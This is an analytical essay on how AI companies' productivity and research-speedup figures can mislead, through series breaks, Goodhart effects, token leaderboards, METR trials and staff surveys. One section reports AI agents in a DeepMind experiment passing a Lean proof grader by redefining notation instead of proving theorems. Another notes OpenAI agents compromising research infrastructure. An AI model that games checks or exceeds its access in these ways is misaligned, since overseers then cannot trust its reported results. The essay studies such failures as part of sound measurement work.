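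Other companies use different units. Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company's new code is AI-generated* (2026) gives the AI-generated share of Google's new code as 25 percent in 2024, 50 percent in the fall of 2025 and 75 percent in April 2026. According to MobileSyrup (2026), Meta set some divisions a goal of making 55 percent of code changes "agent-assisted". If an agent writes ten lines of every hundred-line change, all the changes are agent-assisted but AI writes only a tenth of the code. The two companies' percentages are not comparable, so a company that switched between these units would create a break in its own series.

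Benchmarks change as well. METR's time horizon is the length of task that a model completes with a stated probability. For 2026, METR added longer tasks to the set behind this measure and removed flawed ones. *METR Time Horizons* reports that estimated growth in time horizons then rose from 3.3-fold to about tenfold a year. METR had already suspected a speedup in 2024 from six data points, so the faster figure may combine a real acceleration with the effect of new tasks.

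Logs rarely capture everything, and a change in how much they capture looks like a change in the work. OpenAI notes that its figures on agent use cover most usage but not all, because its tools change so quickly. If coverage rose from 70 to 95 percent, constant usage would appear to grow by 36 percent. Anthropic's system for crediting code to Claude also has gaps. If Claude wrote 90 percent of the code and the system recognized nine-tenths of that code, the company would report 81 percent. Fixing the system would raise the reported figure by nine points even if Claude's share stayed the same.

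Averages per person depend on who is counted. Anthropic's count of contributors uses a twelve-month window, so people who leave can stay in the denominator for up to a year. If a fifth of the contributors left in January and everyone else worked as before, code per person would immediately fall by 20 percent. It would then rise by 25 percent the following January, when those who left dropped out of the count, even though no one had sped up.

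OpenAI's count of experiments per active experimenter has a different weakness, which is that it can hide a real gain. If 50 people run ten experiments each and agents enable 25 more people to run two each, the total rises from 500 to 550 but the average falls from 10 to 7.3. Publishing the total and the number of people alongside the average would reveal both problems.

### New tools and drifting classifiers

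A new tool can change a productivity measure even when the work stays the same, as when AI writes longer code for the same job. OpenAI's measure of researchers who run four or more agents at once is especially sensitive to this, because subagents launched by other agents count toward the four. If an update made each agent launch three subagents by default, everyone with a single session open would reach the threshold. The chart would appear to show advanced working habits spreading rapidly, even though people were typing the same requests as the week before.

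Success rates that depend on an AI judge can change when the judge does. Let p be the true success rate, h the fraction of successes that the judge recognizes, and f the fraction of failures that it wrongly passes. The reported rate is

p × h + (1 − p) × f

If agents succeed on 60 percent of tasks, and the judge passes 80 percent of the successes and 10 percent of the failures, the reported success rate is 52 percent. If the company upgrades to a judge that passes 95 percent of the successes and 15 percent of the failures, the reported rate rises to 63 percent, although the agents are no better.

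A better classifier can also make agents look worse. OpenAI leaves out sessions that its classifier marks as uncertain. If 50 sessions succeed, 30 fail and 20 are uncertain, the reported success rate is 50 out of 80, or 62.5 percent. If a better classifier correctly marks 15 of the uncertain sessions as failures and 5 as successes, the rate drops to 55 percent. A classifier's accuracy can also change without an upgrade, because people start using agents for new kinds of work that it grades more or less accurately. A company can check for this by having people label a few hundred sessions each quarter and comparing the classifier's errors over time, though the labeling takes skilled staff away from research.

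### How statistical agencies repair a series

National statistical offices have dealt with such breaks for decades. The OECD's *Data and Metadata Reporting and Presentation Handbook* (2007) uses the term "series break" only for breaks caused by changes in measurement, not for those caused by real events such as a new tax or a war. Analysts should correct a series for changes in measurement but leave the effects of real events in the data.

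The most reliable repair is to run the old and new methods side by side for a time. Van den Brakel, Smith and Compton (2008), in *Quality procedures for survey transitions*, describe a Dutch case in which a new survey was due to replace an older telephone survey on satisfaction with the police. The new one also covered people without a listed telephone number, and the questions differed. Both surveys ran in 2005 and 2006:

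| Year | Satisfied, old survey | Satisfied, new survey |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 61.75% | 52.38% |
| 2006 | 63.40% | 55.14% |

Joining the old figure for 2005 to the new one for 2006 would have shown satisfaction falling by 6.6 points, even though it rose slightly within each survey.

Such overlaps are expensive when they require collecting data twice. The Dutch travel survey ran two designs together for the whole of 1998, using a combined 14,650 addresses a month. *Measuring discontinuities* (2017) says that in most cases the budget does not allow a large enough parallel run. Overlaps are easier for AI companies than for survey offices. When only a definition has changed, the company can apply both versions to the same logs, which costs little more than some computing and an engineer's time, but if it has replaced the logging system itself, it has to keep both systems running.

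The overlap also lets an analyst link the two series. If the old method gives O and the new one N in the same month, the analyst can add N − O to all the old values or multiply them by N/O. The choice matters for percentages. Suppose the old definition gives 80 percent AI-written code in the overlap month and the new one gives 90 percent. For a month when the old figure was 3 percent, adding the difference gives 13 percent and multiplying gives 3.4 percent. The 13 percent is hard to believe, but multiplying would turn an old figure of 95 percent into an impossible 107 percent.

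Linking takes little work, but it assumes that the gap between the methods was the same in the past. The OECD cautions that the link is strictly valid only for the period of overlap, and that it is hard to know how far back it stays accurate. A link between two ways of counting AI-written code in 2026 may not hold for 2024, when people mostly pasted in snippets from a chatbot.

Without an overlap, an analyst can fit a model that allows for a jump on the date of the switch. Van den Brakel and colleagues warn that if a real change happens at the same moment, the model wrongly attributes it to the new method. AI companies are especially prone to this error, since a new AI model may arrive with a new tool and new logging. Correcting for the jump could then remove the acceleration the analyst is looking for.

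Recomputing history from the original records avoids most of these assumptions, but it is slow and sometimes impossible. When the European Union changed its definitions of employment and unemployment in 2021, countries had to recalculate their main figures back to 2009 or supply correction factors. Eurostat's *EU labour force survey* (2022) shows that fully corrected EU totals came out only in February 2022, and that the more detailed tables remain uncorrected. Eurostat kept the old figures in separate tables labeled historical. An AI company could similarly rerun its latest classifier over old sessions if it had kept them.

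At a minimum, an organization can flag the break. The OECD recommends warning users well in advance, explaining the cause and size of the change, and not drawing a line across the gap in a chart. This takes almost no work, but it leaves analysts with two short series instead of one long one. A company with ten quarters of data and a break in the middle has only five quarters on each side for estimating a trend.

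### OpenAI's restrictions in July and August 2026

OpenAI's research figures had two breaks in the summer of 2026, and the company later made the reasons public. On July 20, after discovering that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure, it temporarily shut down a service it used for training and brought it back with heavy restrictions. Computing for reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts, fell sharply. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) adds that the company paused RL for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and that its largest planned RL run was still on hold on August 18.

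The second break followed on August 7, when early evidence of dangerous hacking ability led OpenAI to confine its Astra model to more secure environments. In the next week, the number of chips allocated to Astra-class models in the RL work that OpenAI analyzed fell by a further 59.2 percent. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2 percent, which offset about 85 percent of the decline. Writing a for Astra's earlier allocation and b for that of the other models, these figures imply

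0.172 × b = 0.85 × 0.592 × a, so b ≈ 2.9 × a

Astra therefore had about a quarter of the total before August 7, and the total fell by only about 2 percent.

An observer who did not know about the restrictions could have drawn a different conclusion from each chart. The total for that week suggests that nothing happened. The Astra series suggests that work on the company's most advanced model had collapsed, perhaps because the model was disappointing. The series for the other models shows a 17 percent jump in a week, which could be mistaken for an acceleration. Opposite movements that start on the same day are a strong sign that work has moved from one place to another, but only someone with both series would notice them.

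Agent spending would have been even more misleading. Willison (2026) noticed that spending per researcher leveled off at around $160 a day, then climbed steeply from late July to roughly $600 by late August. His best guess is that staff had gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. Someone relying on this chart would have dated a dramatic acceleration to the weeks when OpenAI was holding back its most advanced training.

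A statistical test on the RL data could well have found genuine changepoints near July 20 and August 7. In the OECD's terms both are real events, so OpenAI has no reason to link the series across them. But neither shows that its researchers had started working more slowly.

Research may have slowed after August 7 even though the total stayed nearly constant. Chips that had been training the most advanced model were now training others, and that work may have been less valuable. Most of the Astra-class RL computing between July 20 and August 6 had gone to testing safety and security improvements. The expanded monitoring also uses roughly 20 percent as much computing as the model activity it covers, so a chart that included it could show up to a fifth more computing with no additional research.

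The end of a restriction also creates a false signal. If RL computing drops by 40 percent and returns to its old level a month later, it grows by 67 percent in that month, and an analyst whose data start at the low point sees only the growth. A dated log of outages, restrictions, reorganizations and tool launches would prevent most of these mistakes and take little effort to keep. Outsiders would need to see the log promptly, but OpenAI published its account of the restrictions four weeks after the first one began.

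## What happens when a metric becomes a target

When staff begin working toward a metric, it can stop tracking the work it used to track, even if its definition stays the same and nobody changes teams. A log of outages and reorganizations would not show this change in behavior.

### Goodhart's and Campbell's laws

The economist Charles Goodhart noticed this problem in monetary policy. In the early 1970s central banks began to set targets for the money supply to control inflation, and each chose the measure of money that had followed national income most steadily. *Goodhart's law* (2018), his own account, recalls that many of these relationships had broken down by 1975, and that the worst breakdowns seemed to be in the measures chosen as targets. At a conference in Sydney that year, he said that a statistical pattern "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes".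 The remark was offhand and based on limited evidence, and an oil shock had disturbed the same data. Most people now know it in Marilyn Strathern's version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) quotes a broader claim by the American psychologist Donald Campbell. He argued that the more a society uses an indicator to make decisions, the more people will corrupt the indicator, and the more it will distort the process it is meant to monitor. In the 1960s, some American police departments under pressure to solve more crimes helped burglars get lighter sentences if they confessed to additional burglaries, which improved the statistics but made the outcomes less just. Similarly, rewarding merged code could slow an AI company's research as well as make the amount of merged code a less reliable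 measure of progress.

### Four ways a metric and its goal come apart

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four mechanisms, which they call regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. They often occur together.

The regressional kind needs no misbehavior at all. If a metric M equals the goal G plus random error, then choosing the highest values of M also chooses the luckiest errors. With normally distributed goals and errors, the expected true value is

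E[G | M] = μ + (M − μ) × σ_G² / (σ_G² + σ_e²)

where μ is the average, and σ_G² and σ_e² are the variances of the goal and the error. Suppose a company showcases the research team whose output grew most, 40 points above the average. If real differences and errors vary equally, the team's true lead is probably about 20 points. A company that publishes only its three most impressive metrics out of thirty exaggerates its progress in the same way.

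An analyst who knows the size of the errors can shrink the estimate accordingly, and *Embedded Agency* (2019) suggests that this kind of problem is the easiest to correct. Line counts are harder to correct because one machine-generated file can add a million lines. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) proves that when extreme errors are common enough compared with extreme values of the goal, the metric and the goal are negatively correlated among the top scores. In that case, the engineer ranked first by line count may be less productive than the one ranked tenth.

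Extremal failures happen when a metric moves outside the range in which people learned to trust it. Anthropic's code count was flat before 2025, so there is no evidence from those years of how an eightfold increase affects research. Whether a thousand extra lines help or burden a team may depend on whether it has time to read them.

In the causal kind, the metric and the goal are correlated only because a third factor affects both. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives an example from AI training. Informative answers tend to be longer and better, so an automatic scorer may learn to favor length. A model trained to score well can then write longer answers that are no better. Similarly, a laboratory's best researchers may run many experiments because they have many ideas. If a manager orders everyone to run twice as many, the number of experiments doubles but the number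 of ideas does not change.

Adversarial failures come from people pursuing their own goals. In the standard story, which may not be true, British officials in India offered a reward for dead cobras, and people began breeding cobras to collect it. A software company that pays a bonus for each bug fixed gives its engineers a similar reason to introduce bugs.

### Why rewarding one task can lower total output

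A reward can do harm even when staff do not cheat. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) argue that most jobs combine several tasks that compete for the same attention, and that a reward for one task draws attention away from the others. They use this to explain why so many employers pay fixed wages even when they have good measures of output.

Suppose an engineer divides 40 hours a week between writing code, which the company counts, and checking it, which the company cannot count. Let the value of the week's work be

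value = √(writing hours × checking hours)

so that neither task is worth anything without the other. On a fixed salary the engineer has no reason to neglect either one and spends 20 hours on each, which gives a value of 20. The company then introduces a bonus for code. Every hour moved from checking to writing now earns money, and only professional pride keeps the engineer checking for 8 hours a week. Writing rises to 32 hours, so the code count goes up by 60 percent, while the value of the work falls to √(32 × 8) = 16, a drop of 20 percent.

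In the full model, the company pays a fixed wage plus α for each unit of measured performance. The worker chooses how much effort t to put into each task so as to maximize

α × m(t) − C(t)

where m(t) is the expected measurement and C(t) is the personal cost of the effort. The value of the work to the company, B(t), does not appear in this expression, so the worker has no financial reason to consider it. The best contract sets α to maximize

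B(t) − C(t) − ½ r σ² α²

where the last term is the cost of making a worker with risk aversion r depend on a measurement with variance σ². If a higher α pulls effort away from valuable work that nobody can measure, the best α may be zero, which is a flat salary. Holmstrom and Milgrom conclude that the harder the other tasks are to measure, the weaker the reward for the measurable one should be. They also suggest giving the measurable and unmeasurable tasks to different people, so that the reward has nothing to displace.

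Much of research is hard to measure, which is a good reason for Anthropic not to reward lines of code. If a company did reward them, its staff would shift time from other work to writing code until they had no more to shift. The code count would rise and then level off, which is a level shift. But if the reward spread from team to team over a year, the company's total would climb steadily, and this could be mistaken for a slope change.

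### Token rankings and AI quotas in 2026

Several large technology companies experienced Goodhart's law in the spring of 2026. The Financial Times' *Amazon staff use AI tool for unnecessary tasks to inflate usage scores* reports that Amazon set a target for more than 80 percent of its developers to use AI each week and began tracking token consumption on internal leaderboards. Some employees responded by having agents carry out pointless tasks. Amazon had told staff that it would not use the token figures in performance evaluations, but several employees believed managers were looking at them anyway. *Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that the company closed one leaderboard, Kirorank, in May.

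An employee at Meta built a ranking of roughly 85,000 workers by token use. *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’* (Roytburg, 2026) puts the total at more than 60 trillion tokens in 30 days. That is about 24 million tokens per worker per day, or 18 million words at three-quarters of a word per token. Agents reread the same files many times, so high token use doesn't prove waste, but it is a poor measure of useful work. Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, said that the company's best engineer was spending the equivalent of a salary on tokens and was five to ten times as productive. Even if he is right, the best engineer's gain is weak evidence of how much the other workers gained.

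By June, after the bills arrived, Meta, Uber and AT&T had begun to cap their employees' AI use, according to *Tokenminimizing* (Constantin, 2026). *Workplaces look for cheaper AI as ‘tokenmaxxing’ fades as a corporate fad* (O'Brien, 2026) found that costs had risen without a similar rise in productivity. A chart of token use at such a company could show a surge in spring and a slump in summer even if employees' real output barely changed.

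O'Brien notes that the fad also raised the revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, so anyone who treats that revenue as a sign of AI progress is partly measuring the effect of other companies' leaderboards. The effect may be small, since the analyst Gil Luria told Roytburg that the big technology companies were not a disproportionate source of that revenue.

Using lines of code as a target causes similar problems. An engineer who replaces 1,000 lines with 200 that do the same job has improved the software but reduced the line count by 800. AI also makes the target very easy to meet. PPC Land reports that Amazon's head of human resources produced 100,000 lines with AI tools after 25 years away from programming. *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer* (Terkowitz, 2026) tells the company's engineers that token use and code volume are "deeply flawed" metrics, and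 that using them as targets could increase costs and complexity.

But Terkowitz also finds that these metrics correlate well with the outputs that matter, and expects this to last for some time. Both can be true because a metric can stay informative as long as only a few people chase it. Some of the correlation may come from strong teams adopting AI first. If so, pushing weaker teams to use more tokens would achieve less than the correlation suggests.

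### More papers and a weaker sign of quality

Scientists have long had reasons to publish more papers, and language models made papers easier to write. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied 2.1 million preprints (papers posted before peer review) from January 2018 to June 2024 in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*. They trained a detector to flag abstracts written with AI help and treated the date of each author's first flagged paper as the date that author adopted AI. They then compared the author's later output with that of similar authors who had not adopted AI.

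Adopters' output was 36.2 percent higher on arXiv (mostly mathematics, physics and computer science), 52.9 percent higher on bioRxiv (biology) and 59.8 percent higher on SSRN (social sciences, law and humanities). The gains were largest where writing in English had probably been the main obstacle. On bioRxiv they reached 89.3 percent for researchers with Asian names at Asian institutions. Some of this is a real benefit, since good work was published that otherwise would not have been. But scientists who write up results faster do not necessarily produce results faster.

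The second finding matters more for judging quality. Papers with more complex prose were more likely to pass peer review if they were written without AI, but less likely if they were AI-assisted. The same reversal appeared in reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to a leading machine learning conference. Complex prose used to be evidence of care because it took effort, and careful scientists were more willing to make that effort. It stopped being evidence of care once a model could write it for them.

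The study cannot prove that AI caused the extra papers. An author having a productive year for unrelated reasons submits more papers and so has more chances of being flagged as using AI, which would make adoption seem to coincide with a burst of output. The detector also misses people who edit AI text heavily. The models of early 2024 were far weaker than today's.

### Who gains from a high or low figure

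A company raising money gains from figures that make its AI look transformative. Roytburg reports that Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta were on course to spend a combined total of around $700 billion on capital projects in 2026, and were telling investors that customers used their AI chips as fast as the companies could install them. Heavy AI use by their own staff supports that story. Goodhart observed a similar temptation among officials, who may overlook manipulation when it lets them say they have met a target.

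A company whose obligations begin above some threshold has an incentive to report a figure below it. If a doubling of research speed would require costly new safeguards, the company benefits from finding that the speedup is only 1.8-fold. It can do this without falsifying anything, because different definitions can produce different defensible figures, as with Anthropic's two figures for its share of AI-written code.

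Knowing who benefits from a figure helps an outsider decide how much to trust it. Anthropic said that its eightfold rise in code overstates its productivity gain. That statement is more credible if the company wanted to impress investors, and less credible if it wanted to stay below its own safety threshold. In 2026 it plausibly wanted both, so an outsider cannot simply correct the figure in one direction.

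### AI agents that pass the check without doing the work

Even if an organization removed every bonus and leaderboard, the AI itself could still game the metric. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* left out adversarial behavior in 2022 because its models were too weak for it. Four years later, a group of AI agents defeated the automatic grader in a mathematics experiment, according to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*.

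The agents wrote proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. One agent found that the grader blocked four risky commands but still allowed new notation. An agent could therefore leave a theorem's text unchanged but redefine its symbols so that an unproven conjecture became trivially true. The platform saved every accepted proof to a shared library, where other agents found the fakes. According to tbreak, the agents had genuinely solved 37 problems by then, and the grader accepted proofs of the remaining 34 in 27 minutes. About a quarter of the agents audited the fakes, warned others or filed complaints, but they had no way to stop the fakes.

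A chart of solved problems would have risen from 37 to 71 in under half an hour, which looks like a sharp acceleration, though no employee had a motive to inflate the count. AI companies are exposed to this problem wherever an automatic check decides whether an agent has succeeded, and a shared library or codebase can spread a trick for passing the check much faster than word of mouth.

### Telling gaming from progress

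An analyst can start by comparing rewarded metrics with related unrewarded ones. If token use triples after a leaderboard appears, while finished projects and requests for technical help stay flat, the extra tokens probably did little. The comparison fails when staff cannot tell which metrics are rewarded. Amazon's token figures officially did not affect evaluations, but people inflated them anyway. An unrewarded metric may also respond more slowly, so a gap that suggests gaming may close six months later.

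Auditing a random sample measures the work more directly. Reviewers might read 200 merged changes from each quarter, without knowing the dates, and judge whether each was worth making. If 30 percent are worthless, the margin of error is about 6 percentage points, so the audit could detect a large decline in quality but not a small one. The audit fails if reviewers rely on polish, as the preprint study shows, or if an AI reviewer has the same blind spots as the AI that wrote the code. Research value is also so uneven that one change in a thousand may matter more than all the others combined, and a sample of 200 will usually miss it.

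If the work is real, later results should improve too. Osmonbekov reports that Terkowitz asks Amazon's managers to compare the heaviest and lightest AI users on their teams, at the 90th and 10th percentiles, and check whether the heavy users' output is rising accordingly. This is sensible, but the best engineers may use AI the most and also be the most productive with or without it, so managers should compare the change in each person's output instead of its level. Terkowitz concedes that long-term outcomes arrive late and are hard to separate from other trends. At an AI company, the main confounder is growth in computing power.

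When a target has a sharp cutoff, people who game it tend to stop just past the cutoff, which can produce a cluster of results there that economists call bunching. Suppose the target is 80 percent AI use, and about 10 teams would normally fall into each two-point band around it. If 3 teams report between 78 and 80 percent and 18 report between 80 and 82, some of the 18 probably nudged their figures over 80. If the target is weekly use, bunching would appear as an unusually large number of developers who open the tool exactly once a week. Honest effort can also cause bunching, as when a manager trains a lagging team until it reaches the target and then moves on. Looking for bunching doesn't work for a leaderboard, which rewards every extra token and so has no cutoff, or for a company that publishes one figure a quarter, because bunching is visible only across many teams or people.

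Companies that have dropped a reward can also compare their own records from before and after. If token use fell after Amazon closed Kirorank but the amount of finished work did not, the drop is a rough measure of how much of the earlier use was for show. The estimate would be most reliable over the first few weeks, before spending caps or a new model changed how people worked.

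## Staff estimates and controlled trials of AI speedup

When Amazon's managers compare heavy AI users with light ones, they cannot tell how much of the gap existed before anyone used AI. A randomized trial addresses this problem by randomly assigning when people may use AI, so that other differences tend to even out. METR has run two such trials with programmers. The first measured the effect of early-2025 tools. By the second, so many programmers relied on AI that METR could no longer get a fair sample of work done without it. That leaves people's own estimates as the most direct evidence of labor uplift.

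### METR's 2025 trial

Earlier experiments had mostly found that AI saved time. Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024), in *How much does AI impact development speed?*, timed 96 Google engineers on a complex task and estimated that AI cut the time by about 21 percent, with a wide margin of error. But the engineers were doing a set task rather than their ordinary work. Studies of ordinary work usually counted lines of code or code changes, which AI can increase without anyone getting more done.

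In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) timed real work instead. They recruited 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years, and paid them $150 an hour. Each developer listed tasks their project needed, such as bug fixes, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then used a simulated coin flip to allow or forbid AI for each task. When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool or none, and most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The developers recorded their screens and reported how long each task took, including the time spent on changes that reviewers requested. Because they had defined the tasks before the coin flip, writing longer code could not make them look more productive.

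Over 246 tasks, developers took 19 percent longer when they could use AI (confidence interval 2 to 39 percent). They had expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent, and after the trial they still believed it had saved them 20 percent. Experts' forecasts were even further off, with economists predicting a cut of 39 percent and machine learning researchers 38 percent. The developers misjudged the effect of AI, but they were fairly good at judging which tasks would take long, since their forecasts correlated with the actual times at about 0.6.

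The developers estimated that they took 20 percent less time with AI, which would make them 1.25 times as fast. They actually took 19 percent more time, which made them 0.84 times as fast. They therefore overstated their speed with AI by a factor of 1.25/0.84, or about 1.5.

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five, including the developers' deep familiarity with their code, the size of the projects (1.1 million lines on average), and the AI's unreliability. Developers accepted fewer than 44 percent of its suggestions. These conditions may not apply to someone starting a new project, and the models of 2026 are far better, so the slowdown result is out of date. The gap between how much developers thought AI sped them up and its measured effect is still relevant, because as of May 2026 METR knew of no other study that had measured both for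 the same people.

### The second trial and its missing tasks

METR began a new trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who completed more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported these changes in completion time:

| Group | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Returning developers, late 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
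| New developers, late 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

At face value, AI made the returning developers about 1.2 times as fast and the new ones 1.04 times as fast, though both intervals include the possibility of no effect. But in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) call the data an unreliable signal that probably understates the speedup.

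The main problem was that developers did not want to work without AI. Some refused to take part because the trial would have forbidden AI on half of their tasks. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably drove more of them away. Among those who did take part, 30 to 50 percent said they were withholding some tasks from the trial to avoid having to do them without AI. One said they avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

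A trial with this problem can miss an acceleration entirely. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take four hours without AI, and AI saves 10 percent of the time on seven of them and 75 percent on the other three. All ten take 28 hours with AI instead of 40, a speedup of 1.4. If the developer submits only the seven, METR measures a saving of 10 percent. A year later, better AI saves 90 percent on five of the ten tasks and still 10 percent on the rest. The true speedup is now 2.0, but if the developer holds back those five, METR again measures a saving of 10 percent.

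Nobody knows how large this effect was. METR thinks that selection affected only a minority of developers and tasks, which limits the bias. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalyzed the same data and estimated a speedup of 6 percent overall but 12 percent on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. If developers are at all good at spotting such tasks, the tasks they held back would have raised the average speedup.

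Some developers were less likely to finish the tasks they submitted if they had to do them by hand, and one finished none of those. If they gave up on the hardest ones, the rest would make working by hand look faster than it was. Developers who ran several agents also struggled to say how long each task took. Someone who spends ten minutes instructing and checking an agent, and works on something else for the 50 minutes in between, could reasonably record ten minutes or an hour.

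These difficulties grow with the effect the trial is meant to measure. If AI makes people four times as fast, a task that takes two hours with AI takes a full day in the comparison group, so each observation takes more work and fewer people agree to provide one. Those who still agree are less and less typical. One developer compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber, which implies that participants may be out of practice and that their speed without AI may be a poor baseline.

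### What could replace it

METR's update lists six options. The one closest to the original trial is a shorter, more intensive trial, possibly with higher pay, so that fewer people drop out. METR could also give everyone the same fixed tasks, which would stop developers from choosing what to submit but bring back the artificial tasks of earlier studies. Or it could assign each person to use AI for everything or for nothing. That would remove much of the task selection, but even more people would refuse to join, and with so few developers the trial could detect only large effects.

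METR's other three options, which don't require a trial, are to test what agents can do on their own, observe how developers use AI in their normal work, or ask people better questions. It has tried the second on its own staff, using 5,305 transcripts that seven employees generated in January 2026 with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent (METR, 2026). An AI judge estimated how long each task would have taken an experienced engineer without AI, and METR compared this with the time its staff had spent. The time savings ranged from about 1.5-fold to 13-fold. METR treats these as a soft upper bound, and the researcher who did the analysis believes the true productivity gain is substantially lower.

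An AI company could also try an option that is not on METR's list: giving a random half of its researchers a new model a few weeks early and comparing them with colleagues still using the previous one. Few would refuse to take part, since nobody would have to work without AI. If each of four successive models made people 1.2 times as fast as the one before, the combined speedup would be 1.2⁴, or about 2.1 times. Errors in the individual estimates would also compound. A company that believes its new model is a large improvement may not want to delay it for half of its staff.

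No published trial appears to have tested the models of 2026. When METR (2026) reviewed the evidence in May, the most relevant experiments, apart from its own two, were from 2024 or earlier.

### What Anthropic's staff have estimated

Anthropic has asked its staff about productivity several times, but the surveys differ in whom they asked and how the company summarized the answers.

| Survey | Respondents | Estimated productivity with AI |
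|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 132 engineers and researchers | 1.5 times |
| November 2025, Opus 4.5 | fewer than 20 heavy users | median 2 times, mean above 3 |
| February 2026, Opus 4.6 | 16 staff | median 2 times, mean 2.5 |
| March 2026, Mythos Preview | 130 research staff | median about 4 times |

The August figure comes from a study in which staff also said they used Claude for 60 percent of their work, according to The AI Report's *Anthropic Study Reveals AI's Impact on Its Own Engineers' Productivity*. The forum user wunan shared a comment about the November figures from the researcher Hjalmar Wijk, who suspected they were inflated but thought Anthropic had done little to rule out a dramatic acceleration.

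Between November and February, the median estimate stayed at 2 and the mean fell from above 3 to 2.5. But with so few people, one answer can move the mean a lot. The February estimates ranged from a gain of 30 percent to a gain of 700 percent, and without the highest answer the mean would have been about 2.2.

The February survey was also meant to help Anthropic rule out that Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* objects that the lowest probability staff could choose was "<50% chance", and that the survey's title and wording may have steered staff toward ruling this out. Five of the 16 initially gave a more worrying answer. Anthropic followed up with only those five, one of whom never directly answered the question. METR thought the follow-ups could also have biased the answers in this direction,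 though it had no reason to believe Anthropic had pressured the five strongly. Any such bias would be the opposite of the one in METR's trial, where developers overstated how much AI helped them.

The March figure came from a Slack poll. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research objected that Anthropic had published it without defining "productivity", giving the exact question, or saying how much the company believed the answer. A fourfold gain could mean a labor uplift of four, but it could also mean that AI was as valuable as having four times as many staff, that last week's work would have taken four times as long without AI, or that AI did some large share of the work.

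If Greenblatt came to believe that labor uplift was fourfold, his median forecast for the full automation of coding would move from four years away to about 1.3 years. He thinks well-informed Anthropic employees would estimate the labor uplift at closer to 1.5-fold. Anthropic released more information about the poll with its next model, Opus 4.7.

Asking staff how much longer last week's work would have taken without AI can produce a large speedup estimate even when AI brought little benefit. METR's example is an academic who spends four hours of a 40-hour week using AI to build a small website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. Without AI, that week's work would have taken 36 + 120 = 156 hours, so the academic can truthfully report a 3.9-fold speedup, even if the website hardly matters.

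METR therefore asked about both speed and value in its own survey of 349 technical workers from February to April 2026. The median respondent reported working 3 times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how the question was worded. Even the value figures may be too high. Seven people reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. METR could inspect public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. METR's own employees gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew about the 2025 trial. Only about 2 percent of the people METR emailed responded, so the sample was also far from random.

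Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that employee surveys were again part of the evidence when METR assessed Anthropic between August and October 2026. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

### Extrapolating uplift minus one

Some forecasters accept that staff exaggerate, so they rely on the trend in staff estimates rather than the estimates themselves. They argue that if people always exaggerate by the same amount, their answers still show how fast the real figure is growing. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) of the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, use this argument in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* to predict when AI will automate coding.

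Their simplest model tracks coding uplift, which is labor uplift for programming alone. Someone without AI has an uplift of 1, so the part due to AI is uplift minus one. The model assumes that this part doubles at regular intervals:

u(t) − 1 = (u₀ − 1) × 2^(t/d)

where u₀ is today's uplift and d is the doubling time. The forecast date is when u reaches the level of an "Automated Coder", an AI so good that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

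Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimates are an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of five months, and a target of 20. Uplift minus one has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19 ≈ 4.2 doublings, or 21 months from August 2026 to May 2028.

Much depends on the doubling time, and the staff surveys are the main evidence for it. Lifland and colleagues estimate from them that coding uplift at Anthropic rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. Uplift minus one grew twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, which means it doubled about every two months. They lengthen this to 3.5 months because Mythos Preview was unusually far above the long-term trend in capabilities. Kokotajlo's estimate is five months because he partly defers to Greenblatt and Eli Lifland, who think uplift is growing more slowly. Starting from the 1.5 in Anthropic's August 2025 survey instead of 1.25 would make the doubling time 2.7 months instead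 of two, before the Mythos Preview adjustment.

### When a constant bias cancels

The argument holds exactly if staff always report three times their real gain, because their reported uplift minus one then doubles whenever the true figure does. But the developers in METR's trial reported a gain of +0.25 when the true figure was −0.16, and no fixed positive multiple turns a negative number into a positive one. It may be more realistic to assume that people overstate their total speed, rather than their gain, by a constant factor, such as the 1.5 from the trial. The table shows reported uplift minus one under both assumptions, for a true figure that doubles every period.

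| Period | True | Reported, if staff triple the gain | Reported, if staff overstate their speed by 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 2.4 | 1.7 |

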